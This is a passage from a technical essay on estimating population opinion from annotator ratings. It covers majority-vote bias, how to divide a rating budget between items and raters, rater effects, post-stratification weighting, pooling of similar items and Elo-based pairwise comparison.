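| Correlation ϕ | Implied population mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28.7% |
| 0.1 | 26.7% |
| 0.2 | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 21.6% |
| 1 | 20.0% |

ϕ cannot be estimated from the majority labels alone, but dataset papers often report how many panels were unanimous. The expected share of split panels is 3μ(1 − μ)(1 − ϕ), and solving this together with the equation for the majority rate gives both μ and ϕ. For the Brazilian tweets, the majority rate was 21.1% and 37.0% of panels split, which gives an estimated mean of 24.3%. The individual ratings average 24.1%. Without the model, the same two published figures are consistent with any average rating from 19% to 33%.

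The model can also correct in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, where 80% of people object to 40% of comments and nobody objects to the rest, the mean is 32% and the majority rate is 36%. Fitting a Beta distribution to the majority rate and the share of split panels gives an estimate slightly above 36%. This happens because the model assumes that the positive shares follow a particular kind of smooth curve, but here they form two separate clumps.

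Collecting a few new ratings is safer. In the Beta(1, 3) dataset, where most comments draw few objections, three-person majority votes bias the estimate by 0.05. Asking 75 random people to rate one random comment each gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.05, and asking 300 people halves the standard error.

### Dividing a budget between items and raters

The average of NK ratings, with K raters on each of N items, has the variance

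Var(p)/N + E[p(1 − p)]/(NK)

The first term reflects which items happened to enter the dataset, since some are more objectionable than others, and the second reflects which people happened to rate them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives the same split for AI benchmark scores, where the randomness within each question comes from a model's answers instead of people's ratings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies it to K answers per question.

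In the Beta(1, 3) dataset, Var(p) is 0.0375 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.15. A budget of 3,000 ratings gives these results, with a coin toss for ties:

| Raters per comment | Comments | Standard error of the average | Bias of the majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.009 | −0.050 |
| 5 | 600 | 0.011 | −0.071 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.021 | −0.113 |

Every row has the same total number of ratings, so the second term of the variance is constant and only the first term grows as the number of comments falls. One rating per comment is therefore the most precise choice, but three are nearly as precise and also let you measure how much people disagree. With three raters, the bias from voting is more than five times the standard error of the average.

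This comparison treats the comments themselves as free. If finding and preparing an item costs c times as much as one rating, the best number of raters per item is

K = √(c × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p))

For this dataset, that is 2√c, where c is the cost of an item divided by the cost of a rating. This gives two raters if an item costs as much as a rating, and ten if it costs 25 times as much.

The formula assumes that the items are a random sample of the population the estimate describes. A precise average for tweets that contain insults is weak evidence about tweets in general. The formula also assumes that raters are independent and that each item gets new raters. Under these conditions, a researcher doesn't need to estimate the two terms separately, because the standard deviation of the item averages, divided by √N, already includes both.

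### Why some studies recommend one rater and others more than ten

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, also favour one label per item, but for the different task of finding the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers. They count a classifier as correct when it matches the answer most of the rater pool would give. They prove that, with a large enough budget, labelling more items once each is more likely to identify the better classifier than taking majority votes on fewer items. They conjecture that this is true for any budget, and found no exception in a numerical search of more than four billion combinations of settings.

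A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose that each rater gives the more popular answer with probability q, and that the classifiers' true accuracies differ by ε. The expected difference measured against single labels is (2q − 1)ε. Using three-person majorities multiplies this by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items instead reduces the random scatter by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is always the bigger gain.

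The proof assumes that labels are no less reliable on the items where the better classifier is right and the worse one is wrong. This assumption can fail for opinions. Suppose that two classifiers give opposite answers on 100 comments. The first agrees with the majority on 60 of them, where the majority is only 55% of people, and the second agrees with the majority on the other 40, where it is 95%. The first is better by Dorner and Hardt's definition. But a randomly chosen person would agree with the first on 35 comments on average and with the second on 65, so the second would score higher on single labels. That is the right result if the target is average agreement, though not if it is the majority label.

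Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for researchers who need a classifier's exact accuracy. If raters give the more popular answer 80% of the time, a classifier that always matches the majority scores only 80% against single labels.

Pandita and colleagues often recommend more than ten raters per item. They simulated comparisons between two models using distributions fitted to real ratings. For each item, they drew a set of true shares, then generated K human ratings and K answers from model A that followed those shares. Model B's answers followed the same shares mixed with random noise, so A was better by design. They then looked for the smallest budget of human ratings that let a significance test detect the difference. With 30% noise, the results depended heavily on how they scored the models:

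| Ratings used to fit the simulation | Budget and best K, accuracy | Budget and best K, total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) |
| Offensiveness, raters in 21 countries | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) |

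Accuracy compares the most common human answer with the model's, while total variation compares the proportions of all answers. For accuracy, one or two raters were best in four cases out of five, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt. Korn and Welty therefore advise more items for measuring agreement with the majority vote, and more raters for measuring the range of opinions.

Pandita and colleagues write in their abstract that the smallest budgets "almost always" had more than ten raters per item. That is too strong, because across their four scoring methods and the five sets of ratings above, the best number of raters per item was above ten in 13 of 20 cases. The best number also depends on the criterion. For toxic comments scored by total variation, 120 raters gave the strongest significance test, but five gave the narrowest confidence interval.

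The large values of K also leave very few items. With 120 raters per comment, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only eight comments. This is enough in the simulation because model B is equally noisy on every item, so almost any item can reveal the noise, but real models do badly on some kinds of item and well on others. Eight comments would also give an imprecise estimate of average opinion. In the Beta(1, 3) dataset, the standard error would be about 0.07, compared with 0.014 for 1,000 comments rated once each.

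*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* used a similar simulation for numerical ratings. One of its scores was mean absolute error, the typical distance between a model's average rating of an item and people's average rating. Even with 1,000 items, detecting a significant difference between models with this score required at least 25 raters per item. Counting the items on which each model came closer to people's ratings worked better with more items and fewer raters.

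Scores that compare a model with people item by item need more raters per item than an estimate of the population mean does. Suppose 30% of people find a comment toxic and a model predicts exactly 30%. With three raters, this perfect prediction appears to be off by 21 points on average, and a prediction of 20% appears to be off by 24, so a real difference of ten points shrinks to three. With 100 raters, the two apparent errors are about 4 and 10 points. Adding more comments would not fix the distortion, because an absolute distance is never negative and random errors in the human averages nearly always add to it, whereas in a population mean they cancel.

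For the same reason, an average can be estimated from fewer ratings than the ten to fifty at which Kohli's soft-label models often levelled off.

### People who rate many items

When each person rates many items, adding more items does not average out their personal leanings. *CyclicJudge* (2026) proves the same for language models used as judges.

For human raters, the effect on a population mean can be large even with one rating per comment. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that people's overall rates of answering "toxic" have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. In the Beta(1, 3) dataset, 3,000 ratings then have these standard errors:

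| People | Ratings per person | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 150 | 20 | 0.014 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.028 |

The usual formula, which treats ratings as independent, would give 0.008 in every row. A researcher can get a realistic figure by repeatedly resampling both the items and the people, with replacement, and measuring how much the average varies.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* applies this kind of resampling to comparisons between models. In its toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping each batch together during resampling raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 to 2,500 ratings for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error. The rise from 9 to 20 raters per comment, mentioned earlier, was for mean absolute error. For accuracy, one rater per comment remained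 best.

The figure of 20 raters is uncertain because the original dataset had only five per comment, so the simulation had to reuse them. The way to improve an estimate of the population mean is still to recruit more people in total.

### Weighting an unrepresentative pool

Averaging does not correct an imbalance in the rater pool. Survey researchers do so with *post-stratification*. They divide people into groups and give each person in a group the weight

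w = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the rater pool)

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies these weights to training data. The method, PAIR, copies ratings from underrepresented groups until the groups have the right proportions.

They tested it using 3,000 real tweets. From each tweet's existing ratings, they took 12 and calculated the share that called it offensive. They then simulated a population with two equally large groups, one less likely to be offended than this share and the other more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. For example, if the original share was 40% and the shift was 20 points, 20% of one group and 60% of the other would call the tweet offensive. The four training sets would give this tweet the following expected averages:

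| Training set | Ratings from the less easily offended group | Ratings from the more easily offended group | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Unbalanced, 9 ratings | 6 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Unbalanced, 12 ratings | 9 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Adjusted by PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice | 0.40 |

In the set with nine ratings, the weights are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for the larger group and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for the smaller group. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR copies each rating from the smaller group once.

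Eckman and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each set. They measured calibration by the average distance between the model's predicted probability and the original share of people who called the tweet offensive. Models trained on the unbalanced sets had larger errors, which grew with the difference between the groups. The adjusted set gave about the same error as the representative one. The F1 scores barely differed, because F1, like accuracy, depends only on which side of the cutoff each prediction falls.

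The adjustment did not help for hate speech, which raters reported in only 16.7% of ratings. At moderate differences between the groups, the model trained on representative data even had the largest calibration error. Eckman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rarity of hate speech, but their way of measuring error probably contributed. If nobody originally called a tweet hateful, a shift of 20 points leaves the first group at 0% and raises the second to 20%, so the simulated population's share is 10%. The error measure still compares predictions with the original 0%, so a model that correctly predicts 10% is counted as wrong. Among tweets with original shares between 40% and 60%, where this problem does not arise, the adjusted data gave better results for hate speech too.

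Copying ratings adds no information, so a confidence interval that treated the copies as new people would be too narrow. The standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For PAIR's adjusted tweets this is 12²/(6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 8, so the 12 ratings carry about as much information as eight from a representative panel.

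The researcher also has to keep the weighted proportions, because a weighted majority vote would still turn the 0.40 in the example above into "not offensive". In *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) recommend "weighted majority voting" when each person has rated few items, but their version reports the weighted share of votes for each answer, so it is a weighted average. They found that a more complex method worked better when people had rated many items. It analyses each group separately, using a version of Dawid and Skene's model that they adapted to estimate proportions.

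Weights remove bias only if the people in the pool resemble others in their demographic group and the characteristics used for weighting are related to the ratings. Age and gender often predict toxicity ratings weakly, so weighting by them may change the estimate little, even if the pool is unrepresentative in some other way.

Weighting can't correct for a group with no raters, because the formula would divide by zero. If the missing group makes up 10% of the population and the average among everyone else is 0.20, the population mean could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.28. With only one or two raters from the group, the mean can be calculated, but the estimate is unreliable. For example, if a pool of 1,000 raters includes only one person from a group that makes up 10% of the population, that person gets a weight of 100.

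### Pooling similar items

A researcher who has small panels but wants to know opinion about each item can borrow ratings from similar items. Weerasooriya and colleagues treat two items as neighbours if the KL divergence between the items' observed proportions of answers is below a chosen limit. They then combine the ratings of each item and its neighbours into one larger sample.

This assumes that items with similar ratings have the same underlying distribution of opinion, which is doubtful when there are very few raters. For example, a comment that 10% of people find toxic and one that 60% find toxic can easily both get one yes from three raters.

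The neighbourhoods can also become too large to be informative. For four of the five sets of labels that Weerasooriya and colleagues studied, the typical neighbourhood contained between 265 and 967 of the 1,000 training items, depending on the labels and the method of choosing the limit. For the fifth, a set of facial expressions, it contained all 1,250, so every face received the same proportions. One of their models then predicted the most common pooled answer with 100% accuracy, which it could do without learning how people see each face.

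Pooling ratings across items offers little to someone who only wants the population mean. If every item has the same number of ratings and the clusters don't overlap, replacing each item's average with its cluster's average leaves the overall average unchanged. Pooling over overlapping neighbourhoods can move the overall average away from the average of the original ratings.

### Comparing items in pairs

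Narimanzadeh and colleagues propose asking a different question: which of two comments is more toxic? This removes one source of disagreement, because a strict and a lenient person can give the same answer. They combine the answers using the Elo system, which is best known for ranking chess players. If comments A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A as more toxic is

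E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each comparison, A's score changes by k(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B, and k sets the size of the adjustments. B's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. An unexpected result therefore moves the scores more than an expected one.

A simulation with 512 items and 100 raters compared how well pairwise comparison and three-person majority voting identified the items whose true strength was above average. Pairwise comparison did better when raters' thresholds varied widely. When raters instead perceived the items differently, the two methods did about equally well with the same number of tasks, and pairwise comparison did better when it was given more tasks.

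The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items, so 10,000 items need about 13 times as many comparisons as 1,000. A trial with 41 Twitter conversations and 1,640 human comparisons showed the same growth, but did not test whether the results were closer to public opinion than a majority vote would have been.

Elo scores assume that one scale of toxicity can describe everybody's comparisons reasonably well. They are also purely relative. One comment gains exactly what the other loses, so the average score never changes, and a positive score only means that a comment is more toxic than the average comment in the dataset. Classifying every comment with a positive score as toxic works in the simulation because the threshold for the true labels there is the average. In a dataset where almost nothing is toxic, the same rule could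 still label about half the comments toxic.

Pairwise comparisons alone cannot estimate the population mean as a share of yes answers, because that share depends on where people draw the line between yes and no, which comparisons don't measure. A researcher could ask large panels for direct yes-or-no ratings of a few comments across the range of comparison scores, then use those ratings to convert the other comments' scores into shares of yes answers. The conversion would be accurate only if comments with the same score would get the same share of yes answers.
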